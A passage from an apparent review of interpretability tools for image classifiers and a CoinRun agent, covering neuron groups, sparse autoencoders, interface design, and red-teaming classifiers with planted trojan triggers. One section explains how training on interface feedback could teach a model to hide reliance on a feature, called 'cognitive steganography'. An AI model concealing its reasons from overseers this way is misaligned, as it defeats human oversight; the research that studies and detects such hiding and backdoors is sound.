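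The choice of unit also affected which network seemed easier to interpret. With neurons, there was no significant difference between the two. With dictionary elements, people did better on ResNet-50 (85.1% against 81.5%). A possible reason is that ResNet-50 spreads each pattern over more neurons. To measure this, Colin and colleagues scored each element d, in a layer of p neurons, as

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

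where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the element's weights and ‖d‖₂ is its length as a vector. The score is 1 if the element is a single neuron and 0 if it weights all neurons equally. It averaged 0.40 in ResNet-50 and 0.45 in VGG-16, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. If it is right, earlier comparisons of networks that used only neurons may have been unfair to some of them.

The elements probably benefited from how they were chosen. A polysemantic neuron's strongest photographs show several things, and the factorization picks out the one that appears most often, which is easier for people to recognize than the whole mixture. A user who saw all ten elements would also see the less clear ones, some of which Colin and colleagues expected to contain only noise. They chose the most frequent element because choosing at random might have picked noise, and choosing by importance would have favoured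 the dictionary. They left dictionaries for whole layers to later research.

When they looked through the trials, they found that the categories were only partly matched, so some people may still have answered by elimination. This would inflate both scores, but it would explain the difference between them only if elimination was easier with dictionary elements. On balance, the experiments support grouping channels. They give no evidence about groups computed from a single photograph, or about whether people can combine six such groups to explain a decision correctly.

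### Sparse autoencoders for image classifiers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the economy of NMF, since it has more features than the layer has channels, though only a few are active at any position. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the early layers of GoogLeNet itself, writing each activation vector as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ(x) is its strength. The training used 5 billion activation vectors from ImageNet photographs, and the same features then apply to every image.

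Some neurons in mixed3b respond to curves at particular angles, but earlier researchers had found gaps in the angles these neurons cover. Gorton found SAE features that respond to curves in several of these gaps. The SAE also separated neuron 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, into one feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both. In other SAEs with a stronger penalty on active features, the third feature was weaker and the other two were stronger. The strength of the penalty therefore affects which features appear, much as the choice of K does in NMF. Gorton presented these results as examples and did not measure how common they are.

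*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) interprets the same curve detectors differently. According to this paper, GoogLeNet represents the angle of a curve as one continuous quantity, and both neurons and SAE features divide it into ranges. The paper's method lets a single feature cover several dimensions. One such feature stayed active for curves at every angle and represented the angle within those dimensions. If this is right, the "missing" detectors cover further ranges of an angle that a better dictionary would represent with a single feature.

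*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a similar problem across positions. An ordinary SAE computes the features of each image patch separately, so a feature's map can break into scattered pieces even when the object is continuous. The paper proposes estimating part of each patch's features from the neighbouring patches. The 2018 factorization also ignores neighbours, but it has only six groups, so it can't split one object among as many features.

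SAEs also bring back the problem that neuron groups were meant to solve, which is having too many units to inspect. Gorton's dictionaries for mixed3a and mixed3b had eight times as many features as the activations they described. At that ratio, a dictionary for mixed4d would have 4,224 features, compared with 528 channels. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* leaves automated descriptions and dashboards for viewing all the features to future work.

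### Whether a second run finds the same dictionary

If features belong to the network, training a second SAE on the same activations should find most of them again. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured this by training each method several times with different random seeds, matching the features from two runs as closely as possible, and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs. This average is the stability, and a value of 1 means that the two dictionaries are the same. The table gives results for DINOv2. Because DINOv2's activations can be negative, they used two variants of NMF that accept negative values.

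| Method | Variation in activations reproduced | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE that keeps the k strongest features | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The ordinary SAE reproduced the activations much better than the NMF variants but was far less stable. Fel and colleagues took a stability of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts remain and the others are new, though the same average could arise if every concept changed moderately. Their archetypal SAE keeps each feature close to a weighted average of real activation vectors, and it seemed to combine the accuracy of SAEs with the stability of NMF.

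*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traced the improvement instead to the starting dictionary, which was the same in every run of the archetypal SAE, so the distance between runs was zero before training. When an ordinary SAE was given the same fixed start, its runs ended an average cosine distance of 0.068 apart, compared with 0.243 for the archetypal SAE and 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. In a language model, when both kinds had random starts, the archetypal runs ended about 0.35 apart and the ordinary ones about 0.17.

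Their vision experiment used photographs of only one class, rabbits, and they did not try other settings, so the archetypal constraint may still help elsewhere. But their main objection holds regardless of the numbers, because two runs that start and end in the same place don't show that the network's activations determine the result. Likewise, a program that always starts NMF from the same values will always return the same six neuron groups, and only runs from different starts can show whether other groups are possible for the same photograph.

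A display needs consistent feature activations as well as a stable dictionary. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even when two training runs learn similar features, how strongly each feature is active for a given input often differs between them. Those strengths determine which pictures a user sees, so two equally good SAEs could give different explanations of the same photograph.

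There is also no settled way to measure whether people can understand the features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) argues that the usual measures help diagnose training but don't directly test whether features match meaningful concepts. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts an automated score from language models to images and checks it in a user study. It concludes that interpretability is harder to measure than common substitutes, such as the number of active features, suggest.

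## The grammar of interfaces and the systems built after it

The displays described so far reuse the same few parts. Near the end of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues name those parts and present them as a grammar, so that a designer could work through the possible combinations instead of inventing each display. They did this because some displays show what the network detects while others follow a detection through the layers, and a designer can judge the trade-off only by comparing alternatives.

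### The parts of the grammar

In this grammar, an interface is made up of elements. Each element has content, such as activations or attributions, and a style of presentation, either feature visualization or a conventional graphic such as a heatmap. The content belongs to a substrate, which consists of the layers shown and the way the designer divides them into atoms. For example, the atoms of the layer mixed4d can be neurons, positions, channels or neuron groups. Operations can transform the content by filtering it or projecting it onto another substrate.

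The display that compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat" divides mixed4d into channels and uses feature visualization to show what they detect. It then filters the channels by their attribution to the two classes. Hovering over a channel adds a heatmap of its activations at each position, projected onto the photograph.

The semantic dictionary is simpler. It uses feature visualization to present the activations of a hidden layer's neurons, and the released notebook adds a filter that keeps only the four largest activations at one position. The other displays can be described in the same terms.

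| Display | Atoms | Content | Style | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic dictionary | Neurons | Activations | Feature visualization, bars | Keep the four largest |
| Activation grid | Positions | Activations | Feature visualization | Scale cells by magnitude |
| Spatial attribution | Positions | Attribution to 1,000 classes | Colours | Compress, then overlay on the grid |
| Labrador and tiger cat | Channels | Attribution, with activations on hover | Feature visualization, heatmap | Filter by class |
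| Neuron groups | Groups | Activations and attribution | Feature visualization, coloured maps | Project the maps onto the photograph |

The grammar's terms are imprecise in places. In the Labrador display, attribution works as a filter, but it is also content because the display shows a "net evidence" score beside each channel. The grammar also has no separate term for hovering and clicking, although most of the displays depend on them.

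Olah and colleagues mention that one could write all this as a formal grammar, but they found a diagram more helpful. In it, the layers and the ways of dividing them form a grid, and points and connecting lines on the grid represent the content and its style.

### Whether the grammar generates interfaces

Some earlier grammars for graphics run as programs. In 1986, Jock Mackinlay published a program that automatically designs charts from a table of data. It combines basic graphical parts and applies two criteria, expressiveness and effectiveness. A chart is expressive if it conveys all the facts in the data and no others. Using bars of different lengths to show the countries where cars were made, for instance, would wrongly suggest that the countries are ranked. Effectiveness depends on how accurately people read each kind of mark. For quantities, position ranks first, then length, with area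 much further down.

Vega-Lite, which Satyanarayan and three colleagues presented in 2016, leaves more of the design to the user. In a short specification, the user gives a table, a type of mark such as a bar, and the columns that set each bar's position and length. A compiler draws the chart and adds anything the user left out, such as axes and legends. The specification can also define interactions, such as dragging across one chart to filter another.

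A comparable specification for half of the Labrador display might look like this, with an invented limit of five channels:

layer: mixed4d; atoms: channels; content: attribution to "Labrador retriever"; style: feature visualization; filter: five largest; on hover: activations by position

Olah and colleagues released separate notebooks for different kinds of display, but no program that turns such a description into a display. Changing the atoms from channels to positions therefore meant switching to other code instead of editing one word.

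The grammar also lacks rules for rejecting bad designs. With nine layers, four kinds of atom, two kinds of content and two styles, a designer can make 9 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144 displays with a single element, and can pair two different elements in 10,296 ways. One of the 144 would show a picture for each of mixed4d's 103,488 neurons. Such a display would be unusable, as the article explains elsewhere, but the grammar doesn't exclude it. In practice, the grammar classifies interfaces and can prompt a person to think of new ones, but it doesn't generate interfaces the way Vega-Lite generates charts.

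Olah and colleagues cite Mackinlay for the narrower point that a display shouldn't lead users to false conclusions about the model. His criterion of expressiveness makes this easier to apply. A semantic dictionary conveys something that isn't in the data when it shows a picture of a dog for a channel carrying evidence for a car. So does an activation grid when a row of snouts all face left only because the cells share parts of their images.

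Effectiveness is harder to judge because ranking the styles requires experiments with people. One such experiment, by Borowski and colleagues, would rank photographs above feature visualizations for predicting activations. Mackinlay's ranking suggests a smaller change to the activation grid, which shows magnitude by area. A row of bars would let people compare the values more accurately, but it would take up more space.

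Of the article's three reviewers, one was anonymous and the other two, Qiqi Yan and Guillaume Alain, had worked on methods rather than interfaces. Yan co-invented integrated gradients, an alternative to the article's linear attribution. Alain had studied hidden layers by training small classifiers on their activations. The acting editor, Justin Gilmer, co-wrote the paper on TCAV, the method that the article compares with channel attribution. Visualization researchers also commented on the article, and its acknowledgements thank Jeff Heer, another of Vega-Lite's creators, and Martin Wattenberg.

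### Interfaces that Olah and colleagues proposed

The grammar was most productive when Olah and colleagues added a new substrate. One of their proposals used the images in the training dataset. In 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had shown how to estimate which training examples most influenced a prediction, without retraining the network for each one. If g is a quantity that depends smoothly on the weights θ, then giving training example t slightly more weight changes g at the rate

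−∇g(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(t, θ)

where ℓ is the loss (the error that training reduces) on that example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Koh and Liang used this to study predictions, taking g to be the loss on a test image.

Olah and colleagues imagined two further displays. One would show which training images did most to make the floppy-ear channels respond to the photograph of the puppy, and the other would show which did most to make those channels raise the score for "Labrador retriever". A designer would only need to replace g in the formula with a channel's total activation or with its attribution to the class. Computing the result would be harder. GoogLeNet has about 6.8 million weights, so H would have about 46 trillion entries, and any such display would have to approximate H.

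Another proposal was to compare models, for instance before and after training on a new task. Channel 300 in one network has no particular relation to channel 300 in another, so a display would first have to find the most similar pairs of channels, perhaps by checking which ones respond to the same photographs. Fel and colleagues later solved a version of this problem when they matched the features of two sparse autoencoders to measure stability. Olah and colleagues also wondered whether an interface could let people evaluate many models at once.

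The most ambitious proposal was to add the network's weights as a substrate, so that people could change the network through an interface. Because some goals are hard to express as a simple objective, researchers had already begun to train models on human feedback about the models' behaviour. But a person who sees only behaviour may miss a subtle bias, or a decision that was made for a bad reason but caused no harm during training. Olah and colleagues suggested that people could also give feedback on the model's reasons for its decisions.

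They noted that almost all their techniques are differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter what the display shows. Suppose a reviewer sees that a snow detector raised the logit for "husky" and rejects this as a reason. Training could then minimize

label loss + λ · Σ_{z∈D} A_c[z]²

where D is the set of rejected channels, A_c[z] is the attribution of channel z to the class and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (This formula is an illustration, as the article doesn't give one.) One way for training to reduce the penalty is to make the network rely less on snow. Another is to move the information about snow into channels whose pictures show dogs. The reviewer would see the same improvement in both cases.

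Olah and colleagues warned of this danger themselves. If people train a model to look right in an interface, they wrote, "this may lead to the model fooling us". They mentioned that others had discussed related ideas under the name "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent. High accuracy would not rule this out, since the networks that Geirhos and colleagues altered still classified well even though their feature visualizations were misleading.

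### Lucid and the activation atlases

The article's most reusable product was its code. In the Google blog post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan announced Lucid, a library for visualizing neural networks that builds on Google's earlier DeepDream program. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote most of Lucid. The accompanying notebooks ran in a browser without setup, so a reader could reproduce a figure by clicking a button and then try another photograph. Researchers could use Lucid's feature visualization as a component in their own work without knowing anything about the grammar.

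In 2019, several of the same people used these components to build activation atlases. An activation grid covers only one photograph, and *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* extends the idea to a million. The program takes one activation vector from a random position in each photograph and arranges the vectors on a plane so that similar ones are close together. It then divides the plane into cells, averages the vectors in each cell and makes a picture of the average. It also uses the attribution formula from 2018 to find the class each cell most supports, and labels the cell with that class.

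The researchers who made the atlases used them to make predictions about the network that they could test by altering photographs. They compared pairs of classes, noticed surprising differences and turned these into patches, such as a baseball that makes GoogLeNet label a whale as a shark. They tried ten patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the label changed to the intended class about two times in five. They had chosen comparisons that looked promising, and they say that many others would reveal nothing. Still, the predictions came true on many photographs.

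An atlas can't do everything the earlier displays could. The 2018 diagrams let a user trace a channel from layer to layer, but in an atlas similar features appear at unrelated places in different layers. An atlas also shows little about how patterns combine. According to the atlases' makers, it is still hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different networks side by side.

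### Summit, which summarizes a whole class

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes an interactive system that covers all the photographs in a class and keeps the connections between layers. The paper demonstrates it on GoogLeNet with ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs, about 1,200 per class.

The program first measures how important each channel is for a class. For each photograph, it takes each channel's largest activation over all positions. It then selects channels, strongest first, as long as their sum stays within 3% of the total for all the layer's channels. Suppose the 528 values for mixed4d add up to 52,800 and the four largest are 600, 500, 450 and 400 (invented numbers). The limit is 1,584, so the program selects the three strongest, which add up to 1,550. A channel's importance is the number of the class's photographs for which the program selects it.

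The program then looks for connections between neighbouring layers. Before the offset and the threshold, a channel j is the sum of one map for each channel i in the layer below:

map from i to j = Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ

Xᵢ is the activation map of channel i, Kᵢⱼ contains the filter weights that connect it to j, and the star means sliding the filter across the map. The largest value in each map measures the influence of i on j. For each photograph and each channel j, the program records the five channels with the most influence. (GoogLeNet's blocks contain small filters in between, so some connections take two steps, which the program merges into one.)

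Personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, combines the two sets of counts. A channel gets a high score if it is often important for the class or strongly connected to other high-scoring channels. The highest-scoring channels form what Hohman and colleagues call an attribution graph. The display shows them as rows of feature visualizations, from mixed3a at the bottom to mixed5b at the top. Larger pictures represent more important channels, and thicker lines represent more influence. Hovering over a channel shows ten image patches that activate it strongly, so the user doesn't have to rely on the synthesized picture alone.

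The best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. Its graph contained detectors for fingers, hands and people in the early layers. Fish detectors first appeared in mixed4d, and they responded only to the fish's body. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding the fish. The graph for the lionfish, which has venomous spines and is rarely held, contained no detectors for people.

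Hohman and colleagues concluded that GoogLeNet uses people to recognize tench. That is plausible, but the graph doesn't establish it because the calculation never uses the logit for "tench". Hand detectors respond to photographs of hands whether or not the detectors affect the label, and the channels they influence in the next layer may also have little effect on it. Taking the largest value in each map also hides inhibition, where one channel lowers another. A direct test would be to cover the hands in the photographs and measure the change in the logit. The graph did help its users find a real peculiarity of the training data.

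The counts depend on raw activations, so they have the same problem with scale as the semantic dictionary. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that were highly active whatever the photograph showed, including one in mixed3a that responded to the edge of the image. These channels had appeared important for many classes. The researchers removed all five and regenerated every graph.

Summit also lets a user compare classes. In one example, the graphs for black bears and brown bears shared many channels in mixed4c but had separate detectors in later layers for fur and faces of different colours. Another view places classes with similar activations close together. It put "horsecart" near farm machinery in the early layers, near bison and oxen in the middle layers and near machinery again at the end.

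All these examples came from the people who built the system. Hohman and colleagues showed Summit to researchers at industry and government laboratories and planned long-term studies of them using it on their own models, but the paper reports no experiment with users.

### Microscope and the use of the grammar

OpenAI's *Microscope* offered less analysis but covered more networks. According to InfoQ (2020), it covered every significant layer and neuron of eight computer vision models, and also showed photographs that produced strong activations and responses to families of synthetic images. Schubert and Carter, who co-wrote the 2018 article, were two of Microscope's three main contributors, and they used Lucid to make the pictures.

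Producing such a collection can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, and Microscope made the results available to anyone. It also gave each neuron its own web address, so collaborators could identify exactly which one they meant. Five versions of GoogLeNet were in circulation, and a claim about "channel 447" could refer to any of them. OpenAI said that being able to look up a neuron in seconds instead of minutes had been essential to discovering the high-low frequency detectors.

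Microscope's announcement doesn't mention attribution. Microscope's pages helped researchers form hypotheses about what a channel detects, but didn't help them explain why a network called a particular photograph a Labrador retriever. In that respect, Microscope was closer to the feature visualization of 2017 than to the combined displays of 2018.

Several other systems also took components from the article without adopting its grammar. Hohman and colleagues credit the 2018 diagrams as an inspiration for Summit's graph, but they based Summit's design on five challenges they identified themselves, such as scaling to whole classes. "Activation Atlas" reuses the pictures and the attribution formula but doesn't mention the grammar. Concept Relevance Propagation replaced both the attribution method and the synthesized pictures.

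The grammar can still describe newer displays, whether or not their designers used it. The display in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* differs from the semantic dictionary in two of the grammar's terms. Its atoms are learned features instead of neurons, and its style is example images instead of synthesized pictures.

The grammar never became a shared tool as Lucid did, probably because Lucid saved researchers work and the grammar came without software. The grammar also lost its natural venue when *Distill* ceased operations in 2021. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) presents *Distill*'s interactive articles as a way of making difficult research readable.

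## Searching for faults in a game-playing agent and in classifiers with planted flaws

Few designers took up the grammar, but Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata, Shan Carter, Gabriel Goh and Chris Olah rebuilt the 2018 interface for a network that plays a video game. They then edited the network to check what they had learned from the interface, and reported the results in *Understanding RL Vision* (*Distill*, 2020).

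### An interface for a network that plays CoinRun

In the game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies, lava and buzzsaws, to collect a coin at the end. A program generates every level at random, so a network can't succeed by memorizing a few of them. Hilton and colleagues trained their network for about 2 billion steps of play by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to earn more reward. At each step the network receives one image of 64 by 64 pixels and computes two outputs. The policy gives a probability for each of nine actions. The value function estimates future reward. The only reward is for the coin, so this estimate amounts to the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

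They designed the network to be easy to inspect. To avoid the noisy gradients that max pooling had caused in GoogLeNet, they used pooling windows that don't overlap and a smoother rule than taking the maximum. They also reduced the 12 convolutional layers in the original design to 5. This seemed to help most, because it concentrated the object detectors in one layer, the third, which has 32 channels.

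For each image, the program estimates how much each activation in the third layer contributed to the value. It uses integrated gradients instead of the linear formula from 2018, scaling the layer's activations up from near zero in ten steps.

Next, NMF reduces the channels to a few features. The project factorized attributions instead of activations, an option the 2018 article had suggested but not shown. It also factorized a few thousand images together, so the coin feature has the same colour in every image, unlike the neuron groups in the 2018 article.

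The finished interface plays back a recorded game. Coloured circles mark where each feature raised the value ("good news") or lowered it ("bad news"), and larger circles mean stronger attributions. A legend shows what each feature detects, and a timeline lets the user jump to any moment.

### Why example images replaced synthesized ones

The legend uses patches from real game images because feature visualization produced only featureless clouds of colour beyond the network's first layer. Hilton and colleagues tried several fixes, none of which made a noticeable difference. They changed the amount of random movement between optimization steps, penalized extreme colours, tried other objectives and optimized combinations of channels. They also retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, added noise to the images and briefly tried adversarial training.

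They attribute this to CoinRun not requiring much visual ability. The network can recognize a buzzsaw from a small arrangement of pixels. This works on game images, but the network responds unpredictably to the much wider range of images that optimization explores. If so, the method's success on GoogLeNet depended partly on the variety of ImageNet's photographs, and a designer can't assume it will work on a network trained for a narrow task.

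Example patches made the meanings of 16 directions in the third layer fairly clear, such as "coin" or "left edge of box", though one label, "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", covers two different objects. Some features also detect unrelated things at different positions. For example, the coin feature also responds to a white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the player's speed. To reveal such cases, the team made a second kind of picture that shows the strongest example at each position.

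### Diagnosing failures and misread scenery

According to the article, the trained agent fails about 1 level in 200, though the article's test of 10,000 levels gave a slightly higher rate, 0.73%. Hilton and colleagues examined a few failures step by step and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The agent drifted too far to the right in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. The network has no memory, so it could not account for an obstacle it no longer saw. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy.

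The interface helped explain these failures, but they were already known from the game. To find less obvious errors, the team used a statistic that measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the value function predicted. They found two moments when the network misread the scene. In the first, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In the second, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent, grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

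The attributions were less clear at the second of these moments. Most features had large positive and negative contributions at once, and a significant part of the attribution lay outside the displayed features. The team had no good explanation for this. Faults often occur under unusual conditions, so a display that is least reliable on unusual images will work worst in many of the cases an investigator most needs to examine.

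### Editing the agent's vision

The explanations so far could have been plausible stories about chosen examples. To test them, Hilton and colleagues removed one feature at a time from the network and checked whether the agent began to fail in the way the interface implied. If v is a feature's direction among the 32 channels, the edit replaces each activation vector a with

a − (v · a / ‖v‖²) · v

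before the next layer uses it. In practice, the team built this change into the next layer's weights. The directions lay close to single channels, so the edit nearly amounted to ignoring one channel.

The researchers made one network blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, broken down by what the agent hit. The last row is for the original network playing with invisible buzzsaws.

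| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged. This pattern would be very unlikely if the feature were merely correlated with buzzsaws or if the edit had damaged the network in general. The other edit was less specific, since collisions with enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, so the agent may have ignored some while they were moving left and hit them after they turned.

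This is the strongest evidence from any descendant of the 2018 interface, because the proposed mechanism held up under intervention, which is the hardest of the four tests of understanding. The last row shows how much the explanation left out. An agent that couldn't see buzzsaws at all would fail about 32% of levels because of them, but the edit moved the failure rate only 39% of the way from 0.37% to that figure. Repeating the procedure raised that share to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have had additional ways of detecting buzzsaws that the interface had not identified.

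The interface also failed to reveal a more basic fault. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far end of the level. Other researchers later moved it to random places and found that agents trained on the normal game usually ignored it and ran to the end. The agent from the article did the same, yet its interface showed coins increasing the value function's output. One reason for the mismatch is that the value function doesn't choose the actions, so attributing its output to coins can't establish that the agent pursues them. Another is that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level. As the article points out, a network that should raise the value by 2 points there could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, with similar results.

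When the later researchers computed attributions on the altered levels, the coin generally no longer received positive value. Those levels came from a slightly different version of the game, which may explain part of the change. Someone using the technique could therefore have noticed a warning sign, but only if they had already thought of moving the coin.

### Varied levels and readable features

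Hilton and colleagues found the third layer much easier to interpret than the others. It detected objects, and CoinRun also randomizes its layouts at that level. At lower and higher levels, the game has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the corresponding layers were hard to interpret. This led the researchers to propose the "diversity hypothesis" that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. Without that variety, a model can succeed in training by memorizing, and training doesn't favour features that generalize.

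They tested this by training networks on fixed sets of levels, two networks for each size of set. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight features were interpretable, without being told how many levels the network had trained on. The table averages the published figures.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
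| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed over 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the memorization was visible only on unseen levels. When a network had trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each game, as if it had memorized how many steps remained, and its features detected irrelevant background objects.

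The trend is clear, but the ratings are noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The smoothness of the value could also have shown the researchers how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven". Adding visual variety to the game's graphics had not made feature visualization work, so variety may help only when the task requires a network to deal with it.

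### Planted flaws in an image classifier

In the CoinRun study, nobody knew in advance which features the interface should find. Another way to test a tool is to plant a known flaw in a network and see whether the tool reveals it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 such flaws, called trojans, in the image classifier ResNet-50 for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*.

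Each flaw links a trigger that people can recognize to a wrong label. Four triggers are stickers, such as a smiling face that makes the network label an image "bullfrog". Four are visual styles, such as jaguar fur texture applied to the whole photograph. Four are ordinary objects, such as a fork, which leads to the label "cicada". The stickers and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images and the objects on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the flaws.

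Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a sticker. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and the sticker's true area, with a simple edge detector as the baseline. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect, beat the edge detector consistently. Five others did modestly better on average, but pixel value times gradient, the 2018 paper's formula applied to the input, did not. The measure favours maps that fill the sticker's whole square, so a map that marked only the eyes and mouth of the smiling face would score poorly even if the network relied on them. More generally, a heatmap can help reveal a flaw only if the image contains the trigger, and someone looking for an unknown flaw may not have such an image.

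Feature synthesis doesn't need such an image, because it builds pictures from scratch. The study compared nine methods of this kind. Four were feature visualizations made with Lucent, a version of Lucid for another programming framework. Two visualized the logit of the affected class, and two visualized neurons in the layer just before the logits. Within each pair, one used the usual Fourier representation, which builds an image from waves, and the other used a small network (a CPPN) that computes each pixel's colour from its coordinates. The remaining methods mostly came from research on attacks. They look for a patch that makes the network give the affected label when the patch is pasted into other photographs.

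For each method, 100 people saw ten pictures per flaw and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the feature visualizations, the best single method and all nine together.

| Pictures shown | Stickers | Styles | Objects | All 12 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
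| Class, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Patches from an image generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| All nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Standard Lucid-style pictures were no better than guessing. CPPN pictures of the same logit in the same network tripled the score, so the standard pictures failed at least partly because of how the optimizer represented the image. Results with the CPPN pictures still varied widely, from 97% of people identifying the smiling face to 1% identifying a strawberry sticker.

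In the CPPN version, pictures of neurons did worse than pictures of the class, which matters for the 2018 interfaces because they combine pictures of hidden channels with estimates of their influence. Casper and colleagues suggest that patterns across several neurons represent a trigger, and that individual neurons add distracting features. How they chose neurons may also have contributed. They doubled each neuron's activation on ordinary test photographs and kept the ten that raised the class's logit most. Doubling has no effect on a neuron whose activation is zero, so a neuron that responds only to the trigger would rarely be chosen. A 2018 display of a photograph containing the trigger would have selected such a neuron more easily, but the user would need that photograph.

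The study also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, the network trained on images and text, by having it match the pictures to the options. CLIP did worse than people overall and ranked the methods so differently that a researcher relying on its scores would have recommended the wrong tool. It gave its highest average score to the Fourier pictures of the class, which had been useless to people, and its lowest to the patches from an image generator, which had helped people most.

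### The competition of 2024

The 49% score for all nine methods became the score to beat in a public contest. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a modified image-generator method set a new record. Across the original study and the contest, at least one method helped people identify each sticker and each object, but the styles remained largely undetected.

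One entry, Prototype Generation, was a form of feature visualization, and its inventors explain why a picture of a class can miss a planted flaw. Maximizing the logit for "cicada" tends to produce the insect, because it is the strongest evidence for that class, and this hides the weaker effect of a fork. They changed the objective to address this, but the insect's features still tended to dominate.

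A second challenge was closer to a search for an unknown fault, because entrants had to name the triggers of four further flaws in the network without a list of options. The organizers kept the triggers secret until the end. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, two entries named all four triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two, including Prototype Generation, named three, and one named only one.

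These are good results, but both of the perfect entries compared the flawed network with an unaltered one. One of them, TextCAVs, turns words into concept directions like those in TCAV and lists the concepts that only the flawed network is sensitive to. A developer who has just retrained a classifier may have an older version to compare it with, but both versions may share a fault that comes from the original training data. The entrants also seem to have known which labels the flaws produced, because only the triggers were secret.

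One of the methods from 2023 found faults that nobody had planted. It searches about 265,000 natural images for patches that change a classifier's label. In ResNet-18, a smaller network, it found that patches showing cats can change the label of an envelope to "carton", and patches showing young children can change the label of a tandem bicycle to "tricycle". It also found working patches for all nine published cases of this kind, including three from the activation atlases, without a person proposing them. Casper and colleagues still needed people to describe what the patches had in common.

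### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies often plant a misleading cue that resembles a bias in ordinary training data. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), researchers trained a small network to tell cats from dogs on images in which a red or blue patch gave away the answer. The method sorts each layer's activations into clusters and records which ones an image passes through. The paper reports that these paths separated the images almost entirely by patch colour. The purity of the groups, meaning how far each contained a single class, was 0.96 with the cue and 0.54 after the researchers broke the link between colour and class. A purity of 0.5 would be uninformative. The cue was the dominant signal and the researchers knew what it was, so this tests the method only in an easy case.

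*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) varies the strength of the cue. Its images show items of clothing on photographic backgrounds. The cue is a coloured patch, the background or a tint over the whole image, and it matches the class with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, compared with 0.1 by chance. If accuracy falls on a second test set with random cues, the network was using the cue, whatever the explanations show. The researchers also have an exact outline of each item of clothing, so they can separately measure whether an explanation marks the right area. The tint would be hard for a heatmap to show, because it has no specific location.

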